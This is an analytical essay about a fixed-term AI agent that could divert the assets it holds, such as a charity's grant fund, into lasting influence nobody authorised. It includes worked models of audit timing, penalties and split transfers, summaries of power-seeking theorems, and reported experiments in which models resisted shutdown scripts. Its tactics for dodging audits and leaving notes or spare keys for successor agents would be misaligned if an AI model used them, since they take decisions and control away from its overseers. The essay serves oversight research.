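# Why a fixed term can push a goal-directed AI agent to seek influence that outlasts it

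## Why an end date changes what an agent does with what it holds

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, such as planning, writing messages, making payments and operating other software. To do its work, it needs access to money, accounts and computers that belong to somebody else, and owners often grant that access for a limited period. AI safety research has long considered whether an agent might resist being shut down. An agent that accepts its end date raises a different problem, which is how it uses the money, accounts and computers before it has to give them back.

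Suppose a charity puts an agent in charge of its grants account from 1 January to 31 December and tells it to reduce malaria as much as possible. The agent can pay grantees, sign contracts, write to health ministries and log in to the charity's systems. On 31 December it must return the unspent money and the passwords, and the charity will then switch it off.

The charity is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent has *custody* of the account, meaning that it holds assets (funds, accounts, credentials, computing power) for its principal and must return them. Its custody is for a *fixed term* because it knows the end date in advance.

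The instruction, however, contains no date. It sets an *open-ended goal*, under which outcomes still count after the term ends. Preventing a case of malaria next February counts for as much as preventing one this November. If the charity had asked for the fewest possible cases by 31 December, it would have set a *term-bound goal*, under which nothing later counts. A cap on quantity does not have the same effect. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which could go on using resources indefinitely to check that there really are 32.

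This can all apply to a program that has no desires. 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that it is reasonable to call a self-driving car's destination its goal as long as doing so helps people predict where the car will go.

### Lasting effects, authorised and not

*Durable influence* is an effect that lasts after the agent has returned its assets and stopped running. Much of what the charity is paying for fits that description. A bed net the agent buys in March may still protect a child the following year, so a lasting effect is not a sign of misconduct.

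*Conversion* is an agent's use of assets in its custody to create lasting influence that the principal did not authorise. Say the charity's board has begun to discuss funding school meals next year. In December the agent moves the unspent balance to a foundation whose statutes allow it to fund only malaria work. Every pound may still be spent on nets, and the agent has kept nothing for itself. This is still conversion, because the agent has made a decision about next year's budget that belonged to the board.

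The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He counts power-seeking as misaligned only if the designers did not intend it and it arises from problems with the system's objectives. He also notes that objectives can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. Some cases will be hard to classify. If the agent signs a three-year grant on 20 December, within its payment limit, and nobody ever said whether it could bind next year's board, I doubt that any definition settles whether this is misaligned power-seeking.

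### The argument and where it can fail

The case for expecting conversion rests on five premises:

1. The agent's goal gives value to events after the end date.
2. The assets do little for that goal once the principal has them back.
3. Some uses of the assets go on working after the return.
4. The agent can see this and plan for it.
5. Nothing else that bears on the agent's choice outweighs the gain.

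If all five hold, the agent serves its goal better by converting assets than by handing them back intact. The date matters because it changes what an unspent balance is worth to the goal. An agent with no end date has a good reason to keep money in the account, since it can spend it later, when it knows more. With an end date of 31 December, whatever is left on that day is worth only its *return value*, meaning how much returning the assets to the principal advances the agent's goal. As the date approaches, the advantage of holding assets shrinks, and effects that need nobody to maintain them become relatively more attractive.

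The premises rest on the more general idea of *instrumental convergence*, which is that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. In a 2008 talk that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so its goal alone gives it a reason to prevent that. Bostrom gave the idea its usual formulation, which is that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also made self-preservation conditional on the final goal extending some way into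 the future.

That condition is the first premise in another form, and a term-bound goal does not meet it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* illustrates this with an agent that has five minutes to fetch a coffee. If it cannot take over the world within five minutes, a takeover would not help it get the coffee. It is less clear how often real agents will have longer horizons. In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for agents that optimise over unbounded time, though he thinks some tasks, such as helping a company to grow over five years, need fairly long horizons. He adds that an unbounded horizon could arise by accident, for instance if training produces a version of "harmlessness" that covers harm in the distant future. Rewriting the charity's instruction would not remove a horizon that came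 from training.

The second premise fails when the return value is high. If the board will spend next year's money on malaria anyway, and spend it well, the agent gains almost nothing by acting first. A charity could therefore weaken the incentive by publicly committing to malaria work, or by giving next year's agent the same instruction. But principals set end dates partly to keep their freedom to change course, and a charity that uses this freedom lowers the return value.

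Limits on what the agent can do, such as a second signature for new payees, a week's delay on large transfers, and new passwords on 1 January, target the third premise. Carlsmith calls this "option control", as opposed to "motivation control", which shapes what the agent aims at. Such limits work well for money and credentials but much less well for persuasion, because an agent that is allowed to write to health ministries can also write to them about next year.

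The fourth premise is also false if the agent fails to find the plan or drops it halfway, as it might. Training could make this more likely. Carlsmith suggested in 2021 that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe, and perhaps against the thinking that leads to it. But he was wary of relying on this, because such a system would plan using an accurate model of the world while consistently passing over one class of plans that would work.

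The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help to achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Bostrom's formulation treats the two as one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He mainly argues against the claim that AI agents would disempower humanity, which would take far more than diverting a grants account. But the bank robbery is on about the same scale as what the charity's agent might do, and the distinction between the two claims applies at any scale.

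The malaria case complicates Thorstad's bank robbery example. Concern for other people's welfare counts against robbing a bank, but it might count in favour of moving money to a malaria foundation. The case against moving the money would then rest on fairness and respect for the board's authority. As evidence about real systems, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is mildly reassuring about the model's grasp of morality, but GPT-4o was only answering a question, and hardly anyone would defend the act it was asked about, whereas conversion can look much more respectable.

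The gain from conversion could be outweighed by a *trained aversion*, a disposition, put in by training, that counts against conversion even when it would go undetected. Monitoring could also outweigh it, when combined with penalties that set back the agent's goal. But penalties face the *last-period problem*, the weakening of penalties and rewards as an end date nears, because little future remains to lose. The charity's threat to take the account away could deter the agent in March, but it would have little effect in late December, when the charity is about to take the account away anyway.

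Carlsmith combines these considerations by comparing the agent's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue one. The comparison depends on how good the honest option already is by the agent's own standards, how much successful misconduct would add, how strong the agent's inhibitions are against the steps involved, and how likely and how bad failure would be. An employee who considers hacking her company's payment system faces the same comparison. On this view, showing that an agent has *some* reason to convert assets shows rather little. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is similarly cautious about power in general. He accepts that power is a convergent goal in some sense but finds that this often fails to predict what an agent will do. It predicts more where near-absolute power is on offer, and a grants account offers far less than that.

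### What an agent can leave behind

Durable influence can take at least six forms in the charity's case, and they differ in how easily the charity could undo them.

- Money that the agent has moved elsewhere: the bank may be able to recall a recent transfer, but later the charity needs the recipient's consent or a court.
- Contracts: the charity can often get out, at the price of a penalty or a dispute over whether the agent had authority to sign.
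- People whom the agent has persuaded: there is no procedure for withdrawing a belief, so the charity can only argue back.
- Published material: the charity can delete its own copy but not the copies that others have made.
- Instructions for later systems, such as a note in a file that next year's agent will read: deletion takes seconds once somebody has found the note.
- Surviving permissions, such as a spare access key: revocation is immediate, provided that the charity knows the key exists.

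Money and contracts are usually hard to reverse because another party has rights of its own. Notes and keys are easy to reverse in principle, but someone has to find them first, so they may last the longest in practice. Notes to later systems also particularly appeal to an agent with an open-ended goal. Carlsmith adds to the usual list of instrumental goals the goal of promoting the existence and resources of other agents with sufficiently similar objectives, including copies or slightly modified versions of the agent itself.

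### Postponing the end and preparing for it

An agent with an open-ended goal might try to postpone its end date, by talking the charity into another year or by disabling the script that cancels its passwords. Or it might instead accept the date and influence what happens afterward. Most of the published evidence concerns postponement. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions an AI system for scientific research that tried to edit the code enforcing its time limit.

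Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test, which Thorstad (2026) describes in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further questions. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why the request was being made.

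Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think of shutdown as more than an interruption. That seems right, and it limits what the experiment can show about conversion. A model that dodges a shutdown script to answer one more maths question is completing its task. It need not value what happens after it stops, and it leaves nothing behind.

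An agent can prepare for its end date without resisting shutdown. Bostrom observed that software agents can copy themselves, so the survival of one particular copy need not matter much, and continuity of goals might be the more important part of survival. An agent in this position can move the balance in December, let the charity switch it off on time, and still satisfy a leading definition of good shutdown behaviour. That definition, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, requires an agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently.

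*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, or *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024)

 to give it its date, contains a reason to worry less about agents of this kind. If a system seeks power but does not resist shutdown, people will switch it off as soon as they notice, so the damage is likely to be limited. That is persuasive for harm that depends on the agent's continued work, but switching the agent off does not bring back a transfer. The paper's own suggestion for a safe state is stricter, and covers an agent that has shut down without creating any remote subagents, though it concedes that these may be hard to quantify.

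Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build the distinction into a formal model. The agent makes one decision before a human request H and another after it, and a separate variable S records whether the agent and any subagents have really stopped. Their standard for a controllable agent has three parts:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that a request to stop always leads to a full stop.
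- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests a stop whenever stopping has the higher expected utility for the human.
- Caution: E[U | S = 0] ≥ 0 under an imposed shutdown, meaning that stopping the agent leaves the human, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

The charity's agent can be perfectly obedient and still fail on caution if the December transfer leaves the charity below the baseline. But because caution is judged on the total outcome, an agent that prevented many malaria cases during the year could divert some money and stay above the baseline. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this kind of gap with the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power.

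Rules about subagents also leave an agent room to seek influence that outlasts its term. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) requires that an agent not construct subagents that nobody can shut down, but notes that an agent which provably meets all six of the paper's requirements may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". For the charity, that could mean a month of letters to a health minister, who will still be in office in January.

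## A worked example: an agent that runs a fund for twelve months

A small model of the charity's account separates the effect of the end date from the effect of the goal. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured on a real agent, and they are round so that anyone can redo the sums. The exact values matter less than which option comes out ahead and how easily that result changes.

### What a unit of money is worth

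Suppose the agent lends money from the grants account to clinics and net suppliers, then lends it again when they repay it. Each month, a unit of money in the agent's custody yields 0.06 of *goal value*, a score for how far the agent's goal has advanced. The agent can also convert the unit by moving it permanently to the foundation that is allowed to fund only malaria work. The foundation makes the same kind of loans with less care, so a converted unit yields 0.05 a month. Borrowers may default and the foundation may close, so a unit in either place survives each month with probability 0.98.

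The first month's yield is certain, the next month's arrives with probability 0.98, the one after that with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and so on. Over unlimited time, the total is the monthly yield divided by the monthly chance of loss:

- held: 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.0
- converted: 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5

Over n months, the total is the same figure multiplied by (1 − 0.98^n). For twelve months the multiplier is about 0.215, so the total is 0.65 for a held unit and 0.54 for a converted one.

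So conversion is the worse use of the money in every single month. Its one advantage is that it carries on after 31 December.

### An end date and an open-ended goal together

The table compares three agents. It assumes for now that a unit is worth nothing to the agent's goal once the charity has it back, and that nobody is watching.

| Agent | Hold throughout | Convert at once | Hold, then convert on the last day |
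|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal, permanent custody | 3.0 | 2.5 | no last day |
| Term-bound goal, twelve months left | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Open-ended goal, twelve months left | 0.65 | 2.5 | 2.61 |

An agent with an open-ended goal and permanent custody keeps the money where it is, because its own lending beats the foundation's. An agent with a term-bound goal also keeps it, because what the foundation does next year doesn't count toward its goal. Only an agent with both an end date and an open-ended goal does better by converting. It gets 0.65 if it holds the money and hands it back, and 2.5 if it converts on 1 January. Its best plan is to lend for twelve months and convert on the last day, which gives 0.65 plus 2.5 times the 0.785 chance that the unit has survived the year, or 2.61.

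The two plans that involve conversion differ by only 0.11, and both are far ahead of returning the money. In this model, the agent therefore has a strong incentive to convert at some point but only a weak incentive to wait until December, which small changes in the charity's checks can reverse.

The term-bound agent also has problems. On 31 December, returning and converting are both worth zero to it, so it has no reason to steal but also no reason to take care over the handover. It may also gamble. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that can run out of budget, and finds that the best policy can shift from risk-seeking to risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows. A principal with a longer horizon than the agent's may therefore get riskier choices than it wants. The charity, for example, could end up with loans that look fine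 until December and default in February.

### How far past the end date the goal has to reach

A goal can fall between term-bound and unlimited. If it counts only the first m months after the end date, a unit converted on the last day is worth 2.5 × (1 − 0.98^m). This is about 0.29 for six months, 0.54 for a year and 1.76 for five years.

Suppose that conversion also loses the agent 0.5 up front, because it has to neglect its lending for a while to arrange the transfer. If the agent's goal reaches eleven months past the end date, conversion is worth 0.498, which is just too little to make up for that loss, but a twelve-month reach makes it worth enough.

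Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found the same pattern in a different setting, where an AI system can change what its user wants. In their main example, the system can either expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates such content, so the first exposure scores −100. It also makes him like the content, so each later exposure scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influencing Bob beats doing nothing only if the system counts at least three steps. Changing Bob means giving up reward at first, and a system with a short horizon stops counting before it has made up the loss.

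They also prove a general version for a simple class of cases, in which there are two possible sets of preferences, actions have predictable effects and the change in preferences is permanent. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, then influence is optimal for any system with a long enough horizon, because even a small advantage per step eventually outweighs any one-off loss. In the charity model, by contrast, converted units gradually disappear, so their total value cannot exceed 2.5, and an agent would never give up more than that for a conversion, however far ahead it looked.

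Longer horizons do not always lead to more influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which scores well immediately but leaves users disillusioned, so a recommender system that looks only one step ahead chooses it and one that looks further ahead does not. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In another of their examples, doing nothing scores 1 per step, while influence scores -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. If the sequence continues, influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A conversion that harmed the reputation of malaria charities for years might follow this pattern, which would give an agent with a very long horizon a reason to avoid it.

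In their examples, the horizon covers the steps during which the system is acting, but the charity's agent stops acting on 31 December and has a goal that extends further. Their results therefore support the claim that a longer horizon can make influence worth seeking, but they don't cover cases where custody ends before the horizon does.

### The choice on the last day

So far nothing has counted against conversion. Four quantities can be added to the agent's choice on 31 December:

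- p, the probability that the charity detects the conversion and undoes it
- F, the penalty after detection, measured as a loss to the agent's goal
- k, the agent's trained aversion to converting
- R, the return value of the unit

The agent converts if

(1 − p) × 2.5 − pF − k > R

or equivalently, if p is below (2.5 − R − k) / (2.5 + F). These terms correspond closely to the factors in Carlsmith's comparison of rogue and non-rogue options, in which R is the agent's satisfaction with the honest option, k its "inhibition" and F its "failure-aversion".

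| R | F | k | The agent converts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | p is below 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | p is below 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | p is below 0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | p is below 0.2 |
| 1 | any | above 1.5 | never |

With no counter-pressure, even a 99% chance of detection would not stop the agent, since it has nothing to lose by trying. With a return value of 1, the agent gains something by behaving honestly, and the charity has to catch at least 60% of conversions to deter it. Adding a penalty of 5 lowers that to 20%. A trained aversion above 1.5 is enough without any monitoring, because it exceeds the difference in value between a successful conversion and an honest return. Experiments are needed to show whether training gives real agents an aversion anywhere near that strong.

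The p in the formula is the agent's estimate of the chance of detection, so an audit it doesn't know about may recover money but can't deter the agent. Transport operators face the same issue when they choose between uniformed and plainclothes ticket inspectors. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare evasion, draws on Gary Becker's 1968 work to explain that uniforms deter because they raise passengers' estimate of the chance of being caught.

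Operators can manage with very low inspection rates. The same study cites an analysis of about 57,000 inspections in Cagliari, Italy, which found that profit is highest when inspectors check between 3.4% and 4.0% of passengers. With R = 1 and no trained aversion, however, a charity with a 4% detection rate on the last day would need a penalty of 35 to deter the agent, fourteen times what the agent stands to gain. Fare dodgers usually travel again and can be fined each time, but the agent is making its last decision.

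### How large the return value might be

R depends on what the charity does next, and can range from almost nothing to more than conversion is worth. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that misaligned AI systems would value their best benign alternative at close to zero, because their values would have almost no overlap with ours. That would put the agent in the first row of the table. But the charity gave the malaria agent its goal, and if it moves some of its money to school meals, it may still spend the rest on bed nets, so the agent's R could easily be 1 or more.

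R is highest when the fund passes to another agent with the same instruction. If that arrangement continued indefinitely, a returned unit would be worth 3.0, the same as one in permanent custody, and the agent would hand everything back even if p, F and k were all zero. If there will be only one more such agent, R depends on what that agent does when its own term ends. If it converts on its last day, a returned unit is worth 2.61 to this year's agent, slightly more than the 2.5 from converting now. This year's agent would therefore hand the fund over honestly, but the charity would lose the money a year later.

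The formula also assumes that the agent gets nothing after detection, not even R, which may make monitoring look more effective than it is. That assumption makes sense if the charity reacts to the attempt by dropping malaria work, or if getting the money back uses up most of it. But if the charity recovers the unit and spends it exactly as it would have otherwise, the agent still gets R. Then, with no penalty and no aversion, the agent loses nothing by trying, so the 60% threshold disappears and the agent converts at any p below 1. With a penalty of 5, the threshold rises only from 0.2 to 0.23, because most of the deterrence came from the penalty.

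Recovery alone still helps, because it lowers the expected gain that the agent's inhibitions have to outweigh. With R = 1, a 90% chance of full recovery reduces the expected gain from conversion to 0.15, so a trained aversion of 0.2 would be enough to prevent it.

### Why penalties fade as the end approaches

A charity's most obvious penalty is to take the account away. Suppose the agent converts one unit and holds ten others, and the charity responds by removing those ten. The agent loses what they would have yielded for the rest of the year:

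| Time left | Yield lost (F) |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.5 |
| 9 months | 5.0 |
| 6 months | 3.4 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 0.6 |
| Last day | 0 |

This is a numerical example of the last-period problem. At the end of March, the threat is worth 5.0, as large as the penalty in the earlier table. On 31 December, it is worth nothing, and with R = 1 the detection rate the charity needs rises back from 20% to 60%.

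Good behaviour in March is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that plans to convert everything on the last day has more to lose from being caught early than one that plans to return the money, because it would lose its chance in December as well. Both agents would be careful in March, and the charity could not tell them apart from the accounts.

Company law has a version of this problem. In *Finite Ventures*, a study of businesses with a fixed lifespan, Schwartz (2025) explains that a manager who is about to lose his job no longer fears a reprimand or a demotion. For example, managers at a failing bank might gamble on risky assets in a last attempt to save their jobs. However, his main argument is that a fixed lifespan makes managers behave better. Private equity funds usually last ten years, and their managers have to raise a new fund every few years from investors who will look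 at how the last one went. This works because nearly all of them intend to stay in the business. Schwartz accepts that it would fail for someone who ran a single company and had no plans to seek work afterwards.

The charity's agent looks like that exception, since it has no career to protect after 31 December. Game theorists have shown that the effect can spread backwards from the end. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces a series of competitors, one in each of its markets. In the last market, the store has no reason to fight, because no competitors remain to scare off. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the next-to-last market gains it nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. This argument doesn't undermine the charity's threat in March, because the threat doesn't rely on reputation. The ten units would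 have produced something in each of the remaining months, and the charity can remove them.

The penalty could stay up on the last day if a consequence can still affect the agent's goal after the agent has stopped. Reversing the agent's transfers can do this. Schwartz notes that bankruptcy law voids transfers that a failing company makes to defraud its creditors, partly to deal with the final-period problem. The charity could similarly keep looking for unauthorised transfers after it has switched the agent off. Suppose this search lowers a converted unit's chance of surviving each month from 0.98 to 0.95. The unit is then worth 0.05 / 0.05 = 1.0 instead of 2.5. If R = 1, converting the unit is no better for the agent than returning it, leaving aside what the charity does with the money it recovers.

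Consequences for successor systems could also deter conversion. The charity might announce that if it finds a conversion, it will not give next year's fund to an agent with the same instruction. For a fund of ten units, a year of such an agent's work is worth 6.5 to the malaria goal, and this penalty is as large on 31 December as it was in January. It works only on an agent whose goal includes what happens next year, but no other agent needs deterring. The main difficulty is that a capable agent might not believe the threat, because the charity wants malaria work done well and would hurt itself by carrying it out.

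### When the audit takes place

Since penalties are weakest at the end, it seems sensible to check the account most carefully in December. In this model, that can make the agent convert earlier. Suppose the agent expects a 10% chance of detection if it converts in January and a 50% chance if it converts on the last day. With R, F and k at zero, the options are:

- convert at once: 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25
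- hold for twelve months, then convert: 0.65 + 0.785 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.63

If the chance of detection had been 10% all year, with no strict final audit, waiting would have been worth 2.41 and the agent would have waited. A detection rate of only about 18% on the last day is the threshold above which January becomes the better time. The charity then loses the unit eleven or twelve months sooner, along with the extra value of the agent's own lending during the year.

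At least two measures would remove the agent's reason to convert early. One is for the final audit to cover the whole year. A unit converted in January would then have to pass both the January checks and the December audit, and converting at once would be worth only about 1.37, compared with 1.63 for waiting. The other is to make early penalties matter to the agent. If the charity would respond to a January conversion by taking away the other ten units, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 6.5, and the value of converting at once falls from 2.25 to 1.60, just below the value of waiting. Neither measure makes the agent return the money, and its choice on the last day still depends on p, F, k and R.

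Some field evidence suggests that people adapt to the timing of checks. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how often inspectors visited market vendors who sold hake illegally, and whether the vendors could predict the visits. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule. More frequent visits led to more hiding when they also gave vendors more chances to learn the schedule. The vendors were changing how they evaded the rule rather than bringing a single large theft forward, but the result supports the assumption that agents respond to the detection rate at each moment and not just to the average.

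### Uncertain dates and renewals

The model assumes that the agent knows when its custody will end. An uncertain date would remove the known last period, so the agent would always have some future to lose, but it would also make waiting riskier. Each month that the agent waits, it gains 0.01 from its better lending but risks losing the chance to convert if the charity ends its custody without notice. With no detection, a 0.7% monthly chance of a sudden end is enough to make the agent convert immediately when R = 1, and 0.4% is enough when R = 0. A surprise end date therefore helps only if the charity can also detect early conversions or the agent is averse to them.

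The possibility of renewal has the opposite effect, since an agent that expects another year has a reason to wait. The standard private equity fund agreement that Schwartz quotes allows two one-year extensions, each requiring consent from investors or their representatives. Suppose the charity could renew the agent's custody in the same way, but announces its decision only after the agent's last chance to convert. With R = 1 and no other counter-pressure, waiting is the better choice only if the agent is at least about 93% sure of renewal. If it is less sure, it converts, and a charity that was going to renew loses the money because it announced its decision too late. An earlier announcement would prevent that loss, but the problem would return at the end of the following year.

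### Conversions that are slow or small

Moving money takes a day, but persuading a health ministry may take months. Suppose conversion takes three months, during which the unit yields nothing. The best plan is then to start on 1 October, which is worth 2.46, compared with 2.35 for starting at once. So slow conversion remains attractive when nobody is watching. But the agent has to begin while the threat to remove its other ten units is still worth 1.8 rather than zero, and the charity has three months to notice. On the other hand, persuasion may be harder to detect than a transfer and much harder to reverse, so it isn't obvious which the agent would choose.

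The agent might also split a conversion into many small ones. In the model, every unit counts the same, so the agent converts either everything or nothing. In practice, a charity may require a second signature only for large payments, and twelve smaller transfers could each stay under the limit. Whether this helps the agent depends on how the charity reacts when it finds one. If each transfer has a 5% chance of detection and the charity treats each discovery as an isolated mistake, the agent keeps 95% of what it moves on average. If a single discovery leads the charity to review the whole year and recover everything, the agent's chance of keeping the money falls to 0.95^12, or 54%. The agent's trained aversion may also be weaker for small transfers than for a large one, particularly if each looks like an ordinary grant.

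## What theorems about power-seeking imply for an agent that must hand back its assets

The fund model's result came from invented numbers. Several researchers have tried to prove more general results about why agents gather resources or avoid shutdown, assuming as little as possible about the agents' goals. None of them set out to analyse a fixed term, but in one of their models the agent always has to stop, and in another it can choose not to. This difference largely determines what we can predict about conversion from each model.

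### A model in which the agent has to stop

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions, each of which is in some state. The agent holds a pool of resources and at every step assigns some of them to each region. Its possible actions in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and an action can use resources up, give them back or produce more. Anything the agent leaves unassigned carries over to the next step. Its last action must be HALT in every region. Its utility is then the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states:

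U = U₁(final state of region 1) + … + Uₙ(final state of region n)

The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest U.

The theorems define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose the agent does not care what state a region is in. If a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The result also covers an agent that cares about the region a little. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δu, the agent still takes the resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds Δu.

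The guarantee disappears if taking the resources costs more than it yields, if the agent has no good use for them elsewhere, or if it cares enough about the region. But an agent that cares about a region may still interfere with it. In a toy example called the Bit Universe, the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit. It destroys nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it sets some bits to 1 and destroys the rest, so at most one bit remains 0.

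A known halt date discourages the agent from acquiring resources late in the term, because solar panels that take six months to pay for themselves are a waste when fewer than six months remain. It also makes the agent spend what it has. Suppose a plan reaches its last working step with a unit of money left that could have improved some region's final state without disturbing anything else. Spending that unit would raise U, so the plan was not optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the same reasoning in the Bit Universe. The reasoning works because U depends only on the regions, not on unspent resources.

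The malaria agent fits this set-up if U scores the world on 31 December by what will follow from it. If the agent's goal is open-ended, an extra unit at the foundation adds 2.5, the value of its later work, but it adds nothing if the goal is term-bound. The charity's account can also be a region, where each returned unit adds the return value R. The theorem then reduces to the fund model's last-day comparison without detection, penalties or trained aversion, and the agent converts if R is less than 2.5. So the formal model shows that the reasoning doesn't depend on malaria or lending, but it provides no evidence about how large either value is.

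Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also describes a perfect maximiser, and they acknowledge that their results may have little bearing on which plans a limited, practical algorithm would find.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds little new in the theorems. He argues that everyone already knew an agent that cares nothing for humanity would treat people badly. An agent that does care has to make trade-offs, which philosophers have long studied and proposed ways to limit. He adds that the weight on each region is an input to the model, so if designers give the human region a large weight, the same theorem implies that resources will flow into it.

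For the charity, the simplest version of this would be to make the agent value a full account on 31 December. A large enough weight would prevent conversion but also discourage the agent from making grants. The charity wants the agent to spend money only when it has permission, and the account balance doesn't show whether it had permission.

Thorstad also suggests a more selective approach, in which the agent estimates the probability γ that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic and multiplies the act's utility by γ or γ². Hardly anyone would call a transfer to a malaria foundation catastrophic, so the charity would need to use the probability that its board would approve instead. With R = 1, the agent would return the money if it put that probability below 40% using γ, or below about 63% using γ². This would work only if the agent estimated the board's views honestly.

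### A model in which the agent can avoid stopping

Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, use a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward for each state it visits. Thorstad reproduces one of their diagrams, which has a shutdown state and two rooms. A smaller version with one room is enough to show the idea:

- Start leads to Off or to Corridor.
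- Off leads only to Off.
- Corridor leads to A or B.
- From A or B, the agent can stay where it is or cross to the other.

An *average-optimal* policy maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited run. The corridor doesn't affect this average because the agent passes through it only once, so the agent compares Off with the better of A and B. Suppose the rewards for Off, Corridor, A and B are 0, 5, 9 and 10 in some order. Off is best in 8 of the 24 possible orders, and the room is best in the other 16 because the agent can settle in either of its two states. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

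An agent that cares less about the future may choose differently. If each step counts 40% as much as the step before, the corridor accounts for 60% of the weight on the room's side, and Off is best in 14 of the 24 orders. Such an agent will often take a good reward now over a poor corridor with a better room behind it. Turner and colleagues also have theorems about keeping options open that hold at any discount rate, but these require the side with more options to contain a relabelled copy of everything on the other side. They don't apply here because Off gives the agent the same state at every step, and no path through a corridor to a room does that.

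The shutdown result therefore applies to agents that weigh the distant future very heavily. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

If shutdown is certain after twelve steps, every path ends in Off and stays there, so every policy has the same long-run average reward. An average-optimal agent then has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The theorem that predicts resistance to an avoidable shutdown therefore implies nothing about conversion before an unavoidable one.

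The diagram can distinguish conversion from returning the money only if it splits Off according to what the agent leaves behind. In one version of Off, the charity might have its money back, and in each of six others the money might be somewhere different. If every ranking of these seven endings is equally likely, some form of conversion comes first 86% of the time. But this figure depends on how the diagram divides the endings. If it includes twenty slightly different ways of returning the money alongside the same six conversions, conversion comes first only 23% of the time, although nothing important about the agent or the charity has changed.

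Thorstad makes the same criticism with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as stages in counting sheep, and the agent can never leave this network. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Either designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, so the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour from the start.

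### Random goals and trained goals

Thorstad also questions whether rearranging rewards shows how a particular agent is likely to behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't make him a likely robber, because he didn't get his values by drawing numbers at random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

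This objection seems right, and it also applies to the count of conversion endings. But the charity's agent doesn't have a random goal either. The charity told it to reduce malaria, which makes a malaria foundation a more attractive place for the money than it would be to an agent we knew nothing about. The argument for conversion can start from that instruction, without counting goals.

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goal to some degree. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. But he disputes that any known example comes close to the misalignment that a catastrophe would require.

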